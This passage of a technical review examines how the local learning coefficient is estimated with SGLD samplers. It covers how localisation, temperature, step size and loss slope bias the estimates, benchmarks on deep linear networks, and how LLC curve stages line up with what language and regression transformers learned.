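| Setting | Language model | Regression transformer | Deep linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation strength γ | 100 | 13.3 | 1 |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 | about 8,700 |
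| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut-off γ/nβ | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The models have different loss functions, so curvatures are not quite comparable across columns. Even so, under the deep linear networks' settings, a direction with almost any curvature contributes to the estimate in principle, while under the language model's settings only directions with fairly high curvature do.

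### Localisation and temperature

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, measured the effect of localisation on small networks that learn modular addition. They varied only γ and the step size on the same trained model, and the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. The relation between γ and the estimate was log-linear at the various step sizes. They attribute this to exponential growth in the volume of weights the sampler can reach as it becomes less localised.

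The soft count suggests why no single conversion factor could correct for this. Raising γ tenfold raises the cut-off tenfold. If most curvatures lie far below the cut-off, the estimate falls almost tenfold, but if they lie far above it, the estimate hardly changes. The effect of γ therefore depends on how the curvatures are spread, which can change during training. Cullen and colleagues conclude that researchers must hold the settings constant when they compare estimates. This removes one source of differences, but a fixed cut-off can still include more directions at one checkpoint than at another.

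Temperature also changes the cut-off. In theory, nβ should be n/log n, where n is the dataset size, but Hoogland and colleagues found this awkward for large datasets. As nβ grows, the step size has to shrink to keep the update stable, and the gradient term eventually becomes much larger than the random noise. The sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains to explore properly. They therefore replaced the dataset size with the batch size in the formula. For the language model, a batch of 100 gives an nβ of 100/log 100, or 21.7, whereas the 13 million examples they list as the dataset would have given about 790,000. With γ unchanged, the substitution raised the cut-off more than 36,000-fold.

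A finite temperature also introduces a bias when the multiplicity m is above 1. Cullen and colleagues show that the estimator returns approximately λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). If m is 2, the estimate is about 0.3 too low when nβ is 21.7, and it would still be about 0.07 too low at 790,000. They suggest estimating at several temperatures and extrapolating to the limit. This takes more compute, but it would also show how strongly a result depends on the temperature.

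The two groups give similar advice on calibration. Cullen and colleagues recommend raising nβ before using any localisation penalty, because the penalty changes the distribution being sampled. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that stops the chains from escaping to better solutions, and the largest β, up to 1/log n, that still gives stable results. Getting stable results can require values of γ and β far from the theoretical ideal.

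### Step size and chain length

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting, based on their experience. If it is too small, the chain does not have time to spread out, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or cause the chain to diverge.

In the quadratic example, with k = nβ · a + γ and steps of size η, the update rule gives x a long-run variance that is 1/(1 − ηk/4) times the correct value of 1/k, so the direction's contribution is too large by the same factor. At the language model's settings, a direction with a curvature of 46 would contribute about 0.63 instead of 0.45, which is more than any quadratic direction adds to the true LLC. Above a curvature of about 180, ηk exceeds 4 and the chain diverges. Mini-batch noise and the real shape of the landscape will change these figures, but the steepest direction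 at a checkpoint always limits the step size.

Chain length matters for the flattest directions. The variance of x approaches its final value over roughly 1/(ηk) steps. At the language model's settings, this takes at most about 10 steps, so a chain of 200 is long enough in a quadratic landscape. For the smallest deep linear networks, a completely flat direction would need about two million steps, but the chains had only 10,000. Their short length did more than γ to keep the sampler near its starting point. The chains were too short for directions with curvatures much below 0.02 to contribute fully, even though the nominal cut-off was 0.0001.

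Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss along it stops rising, and discarding everything before that point. Even a slow upward slope can mean that the estimate is much too low. To tune the step size, they track an acceptance rate borrowed from a related sampler, which falls when the steps are too coarse, and aim for 0.9 to 0.95. (Their appendix advises a larger step when the rate is below this range. This looks like a slip, because a low rate means the steps are already too large.)

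Other choices have less effect. In tests on the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that the batch size made a negligible difference, as did the size of the dataset they drew the batches from, once it passed a threshold.

They also use the same random seed for the sampler at every checkpoint, so that each chain receives the same batches and noise. This smooths the LLC curve without changing its overall shape. It makes sense for comparing neighbouring checkpoints, because some of the sampling error is common to both and cancels. But the smoothness can make the estimates look more certain than they are. For the regression transformer, repeated estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2, which is small beside the rise of 149 in the second stage of training but larger than the rise of 3.6 in the last.

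Estimates also tend to be similar when researchers repeat the whole training run. Lau and colleagues trained a small image classifier (1.9 million weights) 80 times with each of two optimisers, and the estimate was always around 1,000. The estimate is therefore reliable in the psychometric sense that repeated measurements agree. This agreement doesn't show that the estimate is close to the LLC, because a cut-off that excludes the same directions every time also produces consistent results.

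### How the sampler fails

Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways in which estimation can go wrong, each with its own pattern in the running estimate along a chain:

| Failure | Usual cause | What happens to the running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Gradient term too large | It explodes |
| Non-convergence | Step size too small | It is still changing when the chain ends |
| Negative estimate | Localisation too weak | It drops below zero as the chain finds weights with lower loss |

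A negative estimate is clearly wrong, since the LLC is always positive. But a chain that drifts only partway toward a better solution can give a positive estimate that is too low, and this error can't be detected from the estimate alone. As remedies, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step, a shorter chain or a larger γ, but note that the first two risk too little exploration and the third can overwhelm the geometry's effect on the estimate.

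Sampler settings that work at the end of training may give divergent estimates on earlier checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues attribute this to a more complex geometry and less stable chains early in training. They chose their settings with a grid of trial runs on late checkpoints, then checked them separately on earlier ones. At checkpoints far from any minimum, the chain can also keep moving toward lower loss.

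If a researcher uses the same settings to estimate the curve for a whole training run, those settings have to suit the least stable checkpoint. A γ strong enough for that checkpoint raises the cut-off at every checkpoint, so late in training the estimator misses soft directions that it could have counted with a weaker γ. If the settings vary between checkpoints, the cut-off varies too, and part of any change in the curve may come from the sampler.

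In experiments on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of training runs and kept the settings fixed. They removed the occasional negative or divergent estimate by hand, and report that these were rare enough to widen the error bars without changing the curves. Removing failures would be riskier when someone is monitoring a run for danger, because if they cluster in one period, the curve will have gaps just where the network's geometry is unusual.

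### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models with known LLCs, so researchers use them to check the estimator. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step in between. Many combinations of matrices have the same product and so compute the same function, which makes the minima highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the best solutions.

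Lau and colleagues generated several hundred such networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values over the whole range. The estimates also did so when the estimator was run at a minimum found by ordinary training. In a separate test on a small nonlinear network, SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset and corrects its numerical errors.

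These results are encouraging, but the test was not exact. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC that any best solution can have, whereas Lau and colleagues placed each network at a random solution, whose LLC might be higher. They also tuned the sampler separately for each network size. They used a γ of 1 and an nβ in the thousands, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy at the language model's settings.

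In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark from two kinds of minima whose LLCs they could calculate exactly. "Special" minima are the most degenerate and have the lowest LLC possible for the network, while "generic" minima are typically less degenerate. They tested special minima in networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Calculating the LLC of a generic minimum involves a series of optimisation problems that quickly become intractable, so they tested generic minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

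Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. Two of these, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT adds a thermostat that regulates the noise. They ran each sampler at a range of step sizes and recorded the relative error, the difference between the true and estimated LLC divided by the true LLC.

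| Sampler | Error at different step sizes | Bias by type of minimum |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Near zero on average only where many chains diverge | Too low at special minima, accurate at generic ones |
| RMSPropSGLD | Small over a wide range | Too high at generic minima |
| AdamSGLD | Small over a wide range | Too high at generic minima |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | Near zero on average at some step size, over a narrower range | Differs between the two types |

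Every sampler could give the correct LLC on average at some step size, but a researcher who doesn't know the true value has no direct way to find that step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the LLC's maximum possible value, which is half the number of parameters. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, so its failures are harder to notice.

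The bias by type of minimum matters most for comparisons over time, because a network can become more or less degenerate as it trains. As an invented example that follows the direction of the biases in the benchmark, suppose the true LLC falls from 100 at a generic minimum to 80 at a special one. SGLD might return 100 and then 70, while RMSPropSGLD might return 110 and then 80. Both samplers would correctly show a fall but overstate its size as 30 instead of 20, so metric invariance would fail even at exact minima.

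Many uses of the LLC need only the correct order, and Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested this. They calculated the share of all pairs in which the network with the higher true LLC also had the higher estimate. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved the order more often than the other samplers, and over a wider range of step sizes. The order can therefore be correct even when the absolute values are wrong, although not at every step size. However, the pairs were separate networks with different architectures, and their true LLCs could be far apart. Ordering neighbouring checkpoints in one run is a harder test because their LLCs may differ by only a few percent.

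Cullen and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with a nonlinear squaring step. They derived a typical LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a network with K hidden units that has learned addition modulo p. Their estimates at the end of training rose linearly with both K and p, as the formula predicts. But because the estimates are sensitive to γ, they treat absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

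Existing convergence guarantees for SGLD require that the gradient not grow too quickly far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this condition fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers, and they cite results suggesting that the sampler may never converge to the full posterior. It may give good local estimates only because each chain explores a limited region in a limited time. They consider understanding what determines that region central to explaining why the method works.

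They also tried the samplers on a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. They computed refined LLCs, which are estimated by perturbing only one component of the network, in this case a single attention head. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, unlike SGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned an error value, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign.

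## What does the estimator return before training has settled?

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, but the formula for estimating it gives a number at any checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they studied are typically not at a local minimum. They applied the estimator throughout training partly because Lau and colleagues had recovered correct values at weights found by ordinary training, which may not have been exact minima. They also cite *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), in which Chen, Lau and colleagues got sensible values throughout the training of small autoencoders. Hoogland and colleagues find it "a priori quite surprising" that the procedure works at all far from a minimum, because the chains might be expected to follow directions in which the loss falls. With strong enough localisation, however,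 they got stable estimates at every checkpoint.

If the loss curves downward along some direction with curvature −a, localisation, the pull toward the checkpoint, stops the chain from running away as long as γ is greater than nβ · a. At the language model's settings, it can do this for downward curvature of up to 4.6. Stable estimates therefore show that the pull was strong enough, but not that the checkpoint was near a minimum.

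Researchers don't agree on how strong the pull should be. Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 even when chains fall to lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used a γ of only 0.01 with an nβ of 30. With a pull that weak, the sampler stays near the checkpoint mainly because its steps are small and its chains are limited in length.

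### The LLC of a different loss?

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the estimates look reasonable because the procedure may be returning the LLC of "a different potential", meaning another loss function that has a critical point (a place where the slope is zero) at the current weights. They leave the theory to future work.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, propose a candidate for this other loss. They break the distribution of text into patterns called modes, which range from strong, such as very common word pairs, to weak. Removing the weak modes gives a simplified distribution with its own loss. They prove that LLC estimates for the two losses will be close if the network's gradients and predictions hardly respond to the removed modes. A network in the middle of training might then be at a minimum of the loss on the patterns it has learned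 so far, even though it is not at a minimum of the full loss. Chen and Murfet consider this more reasonable than assuming a minimum of the full loss, but say they have not completely resolved the question.

The theorem applies only under strong localisation, which requires the curvature everywhere the sampler goes to be less than γ/nβ, the cut-off from the soft count. Chen and Murfet give γ = 300 and nβ = 10 for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, so the curvature would have to stay below 30. They found no measurements for large transformers, but an image classifier with 270,000 weights had a maximum curvature of about 150. When every direction is below the cut-off, the estimate behaves much like a rescaled measure of curvature.

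The theorem also can't explain estimates where the full loss is steep. If a checkpoint is a minimum of the simplified loss, the simplified loss has zero slope there, so the difference between the two slopes is just the slope of the full loss. The theorem's bound on the gap between the estimates grows with this difference, and on a steep slope it is too loose to be useful.

Even if the conjecture is correct, estimates from different points in training are hard to compare, because the loss the network has minimised changes as it learns more patterns. An early estimate would be an LLC relative to common word pairs, and a later one would also cover rarer patterns. Comparing them would be like comparing LLCs on two different datasets.

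### What a slope does to the estimate

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a slope with no curvature at all. Cai writes t for the inverse temperature nβ and expresses localisation as a radius h, with γ = 1/h². Let x be the displacement from the checkpoint, and suppose the loss changes by g · x, where g is the gradient. The localised posterior is then

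p(x) ∝ exp(−t g · x − |x|²/(2h²)).

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with variance h² in every direction, centred at −th²g instead of at the checkpoint. The sampler has moved downhill. The average change in loss is g · (−th²g) = −th²|g|², and the usual estimate multiplies it by t:

usual estimate = −t²h²|g|².

Another estimator, explained below, multiplies the variance of the loss by t². The variance of g · x is h²|g|², so

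variance-based estimate = +t²h²|g|².

The two estimates have the same size but opposite signs. Neither measures degeneracy, because a uniform slope has no minimum and so no LLC.

For example, with the language model's settings, t = 21.7 and h = 0.1, and a gradient of length 1, the sampler's centre moves 21.7 × 0.01 = 0.217 downhill. The average loss is therefore 0.217 below the checkpoint's, and the usual estimate is 21.7 × (−0.217) = −4.7. The loss along the chain has a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, so the variance-based estimate is 21.7² × 0.01 = 4.7. Doubling the gradient's length would quadruple both estimates.

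Real checkpoints have both slope and curvature. For a small radius, Cai's formulas give

usual estimate ≈ (th²/2) × (Hessian trace) − t²h²|g|².

A shrinking gradient can therefore raise the estimate by itself. If the curvature stayed the same while the gradient's length fell from 3 to 0, the language model's estimate would rise by about 42, compared with its actual net rise of 58 over training. The true effect depends on the gradient of the full loss at each checkpoint and could be much smaller.

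Stronger localisation doesn't solve this problem. Both terms shrink with h², so reducing the radius leaves the slope's share unchanged. A smaller radius makes the variance-based estimate worse, because the curvature's contribution there shrinks with h⁴ and the slope's only with h². At a small enough radius, that estimate measures almost entirely slope.

### Estimating from the spread of losses

The variance-based estimator comes from *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019). "Real log canonical threshold" is another name for the learning coefficient. At a minimum, the estimator relies on the same gamma distribution of excess loss as the usual estimator. The distribution has mean λ/t and variance λ/t², so multiplying the variance by t² also gives λ.

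The variance has the advantage of needing no reference loss. The usual estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss, which is the right baseline only if the checkpoint is at a local minimum. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance, so we can compute it without knowing the loss at the minimum.

Imai proved that the estimate converges to the true coefficient as the data grow, and tested the estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions whose true coefficient is 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 observations and 0.764 with 1,000. But the proof assumes that the sampler covers the whole posterior, without localisation, and that each loss comes from the full dataset.

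Researchers usually compute a neural network's loss on small random batches, so the same weights give different losses on different batches. This noise mostly cancels in an average, but it adds to a variance, which the estimator then multiplies by t². Cai shows this with a model that has one weight u, a loss of u² and a true LLC of 0.5. The noise in each evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.002, and Cai averages 64 evaluations at every step. With t = 10,000, the noise still adds 10,000² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate, and the uncorrected estimate was 6.83.

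Cai's correction computes the loss on N separate batches at each point on the chain. The weights don't move between batches, so the N values differ only because of noise. Dividing their variance by N estimates how much variance the noise adds to their average. The correction averages this amount over the chain and subtracts it from the variance of the averages. In the one-weight example, the corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 that exact calculation gives for a sampler with that step size. Cai proves that the correction is right on average for any given path of the chain, provided the evaluation batches are independent of those that steer the sampler. It doesn't correct errors in the path itself or remove the effect of slope.

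### Five networks trained on handwritten digits

Cai tested these estimators on five small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks differed only in their seeds and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. At each checkpoint, Cai ran the sampler five times with t = 10,000 and evaluated the loss on 512 batches of 64 images at every step.

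Three of the readings are t times the difference between the average loss along the chain and a reference loss. The usual estimate uses the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, the second version uses the lowest loss on the same chain, and the third uses the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Reading | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 | Change from 40 to 100 |
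|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.793 | 0.070 | 0.016 | −0.053 |
| Usual estimate (checkpoint's loss) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 | +121 |
| Lowest loss on the same chain | 235 | 117 | 91 | −26 |
| Lowest loss on the final chain | 4,323 | 503 | 91 | −412 |
| Raw variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 | −242 |
| Corrected variance | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | +48 |

The usual estimate was negative until epoch 8. At initialisation it was −15,513. Dividing by t shows that the average loss along the chain was about 0.75, which is 1.55 below the starting loss of 2.30 and slightly lower than the networks reached in their first epoch of training. In effect, the sampler was training the network instead of exploring the surroundings of the checkpoint. The variance was still positive, as in the linear case. If the loss had been linear, the corrected variance would have matched the size of the usual estimate, but it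 was only 4,650, so the loss was far from linear over the region the sampler covered.

Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimates moved in different directions. The usual estimate rose because the checkpoint's own loss fell by 0.053 while the average loss along the chain fell by only 0.041. The version that uses the chain's lowest loss fell, although it uses the same average. The final-chain version also fell, mostly because the loss was still decreasing, so we can infer little from its fall about the geometry at any one checkpoint.

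Between epochs 40 and 100, raw variance fell in all five networks while corrected variance rose. Batch noise accounts for all of the difference. It made up 55 percent of raw variance at epoch 1, 78 percent at epoch 40 and 59 percent at epoch 100. From epoch 40 to epoch 100 the noise fell by about 290, so raw variance fell even though the rest of it rose by 48. Starting the comparison at epoch 40 hardly affects this result. Corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in every network, and from any starting point between epochs 30 and 60, average raw variance falls and average corrected variance rises.

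### Changing the radius and removing the slope

Cai repeated the measurements at four radii. Each radius is a multiplier times the typical weight size at that checkpoint, so it changes as the weights grow or shrink during training.

| Radius multiplier | Corrected, epoch 1 | Corrected, epoch 40 | Corrected, epoch 100 | Late change, corrected | Late change, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | +5.5 | −346 |
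| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | +48 | −242 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | +101 | −8 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | +53 | +76 |

Corrected variance fell early in all 20 combinations of network and radius, and rose late in 19 of them. This pattern is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the changes varied widely with the radius. The reading at epoch 1 was 18 times the reading at epoch 40 at the smallest radius, and 1.5 times at the largest.

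Increasing the radius eightfold also raised the reading at epoch 40 thirteenfold. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, however, that enlarging the neighbourhood around a point can never raise its LLC, because the most degenerate point in the neighbourhood determines the value.

Cai then tried to remove the slope's effect by using the gradient on the full training set to predict the loss at each point of the chain from the slope alone. Cai subtracted this prediction and computed the corrected variance of the remainder. That variance rose between epochs 40 and 100 in only 3 of the 20 combinations, so the rebound mostly disappeared.

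At the main radius, the rise of 48 is the sum of three changes. The variance of the remainder fell by 65 and the variance of the slope's prediction fell by 167, so the rebound came from their covariance term, which rose by 280. The remainder varies greatly with the radius, so Cai doesn't treat it as a clean measure of curvature, but does conclude that corrected variance is neither an LLC nor a pure measure of curvature.

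The same figures suggest that the late rise in the usual estimate could have happened without any change in degeneracy. In a quadratic landscape that curves upward, a slope lowers the usual estimate by between half and all of the scaled variance of the slope's prediction. That variance fell by 167 between epochs 40 and 100, so the fading slope could have raised the usual estimate by about 80 to 170. The observed rise was 121. This calculation is very rough, because the loss was not quadratic over these distances.

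Cai's study covers one small architecture on one easy dataset and doesn't correct for the sampler's finite step size. It also doesn't establish whether the turn near epoch 40 corresponds to any change in what the networks had learned.

### What the shape of the curve can still show

Early in training, an LLC estimate may combine a positive contribution from curvature with a negative one from slope. As training settles, the slope's contribution fades and the estimate measures something closer to degeneracy. This shift in what the estimate measures is an example of gamma change. A fixed alarm threshold would be particularly unreliable during this period, since the estimate could cross it just because the network is approaching a minimum.

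One way around the problem is to replace the loss with KL divergence, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does. KL divergence measures how much the altered network's predictions differ from the original's. It is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum and no slope distorts the result. However, the resulting estimate measures how freely the weights can move without changing the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour fits the data. This is a different quantity from the LLC, and it would need its own evidence of a link to internal structure.

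The shape of an LLC curve is still worth attention. Chen and colleagues describe their autoencoders' loss and LLC estimate as "opposing staircases", one descending and one rising, with long flat steps near critical points. They also calculated some exact values. In a network that compresses six features into two dimensions, one common arrangement has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, and a better one has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The loss has zero slope at both, so comparing estimates from one flat step to the next avoids most of the problem, even if the readings in between are hard to interpret. It is less clear how far this extends to larger models, where the loss rarely stays flat and the estimate could also plateau because changes in slope and curvature cancel.

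In the small-radius formula, a shrinking slope can only raise the usual estimate. So if the estimate falls while the slope shrinks, as may have happened late in the training of Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, something else about the geometry must have changed. A rise early in training is more ambiguous, because a shrinking slope could have caused it.

Agreement between seeds does not rule out a distorted reading, because independent runs pass through similar slopes at similar times and can all reproduce the same distortion. Hoogland and colleagues found the same first four stages in all five runs of their language model, which shows that the curve's shape is not specific to one run. But Cai's five networks also agreed with one another on each reading, even though the readings moved in opposite directions.

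Researchers can estimate the size of this distortion by computing the gradient at each checkpoint and comparing t²h²|g|² with the change in the curve. They need to use the full dataset because the noise in a single batch makes the gradient look longer than it is. At the language model's settings, a gradient of length 0.1 would lower the estimate by only about 0.05, too little to explain a rise of 20, whereas a gradient of length 2 would lower it by about 19.

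## Does a rise or fall in the estimate mean the same thing at every stage?

Even when the slope at a checkpoint is small enough to ignore, researchers still have to find out what the network learned or lost as the estimate changed. In the most detailed attempt at this, Hoogland and colleagues divided two training runs into stages using only the LLC curve, then looked inside the networks to see what had changed in each stage.

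One network was a language model with about 3 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It had two layers of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The other was a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights, trained for 500,000 steps on synthetic problems, each with its own hidden linear rule. For each problem, the network was given some inputs with their noisy outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. Because the rule changed from problem to problem, the network could do well only by inferring it from those examples, an ability known as in-context learning.

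### Plateaus as stage boundaries

A stage ends where the LLC curve is flat. Hoogland and colleagues located these points by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates and calculating its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. At a peak or trough, the slope passes through zero, so the boundary is clear. When the curve only levels off partway through a rise or fall, the slope may not reach zero, so they also accept points where the curve is flattest and its slope is below a set tolerance.

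The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is ordinary or logarithmic. The time scale matters a great deal for pauses. If the estimate rises by 1 every thousand steps, its slope in logarithmic time is 1 at step 1,000 but 50 at step 50,000, so the same steady rise could look like a plateau early in training and like rapid change later. Peaks and troughs stay in the same place on either scale. In each network, two of the four boundaries are peaks or troughs, and the other two are pauses.

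| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which word follows which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |
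| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalisation weights go to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression transformer.

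### What the rises accompany

The evidence for the language model's stages comes from tests designed for each kind of structure. Around the end of LM1, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words), and were within 0.3 nats of a perfect match. In LM2, the model got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. It also began to use its positional embedding, the weights that encode where each token stands in the text. Setting those weights to zero barely changed the loss during LM1 but raised it from LM2 on.

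The next two stages, LM3 and LM4, produced the induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads in the first layer, which attend to the token just before the current one, strengthened during both stages. Induction heads in the second layer, which attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, formed in LM4. In LM4, the model also became better at predicting tokens late in a text relative to early ones, as one would expect if it had started to use the context.

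The estimate rose while the model learned three different things, and the size of each rise is a poor guide to its importance. A threshold of 20 or more would have flagged the rises for word pairs and common phrases but missed the one for the induction circuit, one of the structures that motivated the field. One plausible reason is that a big table may well need more precisely set weights than a general rule. Bigram statistics amount to a large table, since a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens allows 25 million pairs, whereas induction is one rule that applies to any token. The fading slope could also have inflated the rise in LM1, which covers the very start of training.

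A single structure can also develop across several stages. In LM2, the heads that later made up the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to a shared part of the model's internal state, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. The circuit therefore took shape over three stages, during which the estimate rose, fell and rose again.

In LM5 the loss fell by 0.34, almost as much as in LM4, so the model must have learned something. But Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in its structure or behaviour, and the estimate hardly moved. They do not claim their list of changes is complete, and they expect only large-scale developments to produce visible plateaus. They also chose many of their tests to look for structures that earlier research had found in similar models. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out,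 researchers have so far matched LLC transitions to known events mainly after training.

The first four stages were the same in all five runs of the language model, but in three runs the procedure split LM5 into further stages. Because the estimates are noisy late in training, Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split. The regression transformer's five stages were the same for all five seeds. Five matches out of five is good evidence that a pattern is common, but at the 95 percent confidence level, the pattern could still appear in only 55 percent of runs.

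Stages can also be defined by behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does this for an agent that learns to find the shortest path across a small grid. Its phases are periods of roughly constant regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible. The estimate rose rapidly at the transitions and was higher in later phases. In the first phase it was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 seeds, so at least in this small problem, its level was fairly comparable between runs at the same stage of learning. This does not establish whether equal rises at different transitions represent equal amounts of learning.

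### What the falls accompany

The estimate fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4, and the loss improved in all three stages. In the regression transformer, part of the fall is probably due to a collapse in the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the network's internal signals, as Hoogland and colleagues conjecture. Many of these weights went to zero in LR3 and LR4, so the network's output came to depend on only a handful of internal dimensions. Changes to many other weights then had no effect on the output, which lowers the LLC.

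Similar simplification had already begun near the end of LR2, while the estimate was still rising. The embeddings were starting to collapse into a smaller space, and several attention heads had settled into fixed patterns that did not depend on the input. Presumably, whatever else the network was learning raised the estimate by more than these changes lowered it.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the study, says he predicted such falls in mid-2023 from the free-energy formula, nℓ + λ log n. If the loss (ℓ) stays the same, a lower LLC (λ) still reduces the free energy, so the LLC should fall during some stages in which the loss hardly changes. Murfet compares these stages to pruning in the developing brain, which removes connections it no longer needs. He also suggests that components whose curves rise and then fall should afterwards be harder to change by further training.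 Researchers could test this by retraining the components on new data.

His prediction fits the regression transformer better than the language model. The regression loss fell by only 0.12 over the 280,000 steps of LR3 and LR4, after falling by 2.21 in the previous 39,000 steps. But the language model's loss was not constant in LM3. It fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, about twice as fast per step as in LM4.

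The formula also doesn't explain the timing. If we treat the estimates as true LLCs, the free energy changed by about −0.05n − 44.1 log n over LR4, which is negative for any n above 1. A Bayesian learner that followed these two terms would have preferred the later solution from the start, however little data it had. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* notes that the usual trade-off between loss and complexity does not explain falls in complexity, though the formula's smaller terms might. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of these stages an open problem.

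Another kind of fall occurs in transformers that sort lists of numbers. Urdshals and Nasufi (2024), in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, trained several of them on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. A model with one attention head sorted perfectly by about step 100, but its estimate fell around step 1,000 with no change in accuracy. In a model with two heads, the estimate began to fall as the heads specialised in different ranges of numbers. They think this specialisation is a simpler solution and explains the fall, but say their evidence is not conclusive. When they added noise to the training data, the heads did not specialise and the estimate did not fall, which supports their view.

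Other changes in the same experiments did not show up in the estimate. In the two-head model, the heads' internal patterns became cleaner and more regular late in training, and in the noisy run, the patterns became simpler after about 2,400 steps. In a transformer trained to compute running totals, the estimate rose and levelled off as accuracy reached 100 percent. It did not fall, and the model showed no simplification.

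### Is complexity one construct?

Whether these rises and falls always mean the same thing depends on what the LLC estimate is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure the amount of organised structure in the network, it does not meet even the weak requirement that it rise as structure increases. The sorting transformer's heads became more specialised while its estimate fell, and previous-token heads formed in LM3 during a small decline in the estimate.

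If the construct is how precisely the weights have to be set, the same observations are consistent with each other. Memorising a table makes more weights matter, and dividing labour or switching off normalisation weights makes fewer matter. But under this reading, as when complexity is defined as the LLC itself, we can't infer anything about mechanisms from the estimate.

A third possible construct is the length of the shortest program that does what the network does. In a comment in the online discussion *Is restricting human agency fine if humans have little control over where*, Murfet argues that the LLC is only a lower bound on this length in neural networks, not a useful approximation to it. A lower bound can double from 10 to 20 while the program length stays at 50, so even a perfectly measured rise in the LLC doesn't necessarily mean that the shortest program has become longer.

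The factor model suggests another difficulty. Suppose that learning adds to the score and pruning subtracts from it:

score = a + b₁ × (content learned) − b₂ × (redundancy removed) + e.

A single curve shows only the net change. The fall of 1.57 in LM3 might reflect only a small amount of pruning, or it might combine a gain of 10 with a loss of 11.57. Researchers need to measure the parts of the network separately to distinguish these cases.

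### One head or one kind of data at a time

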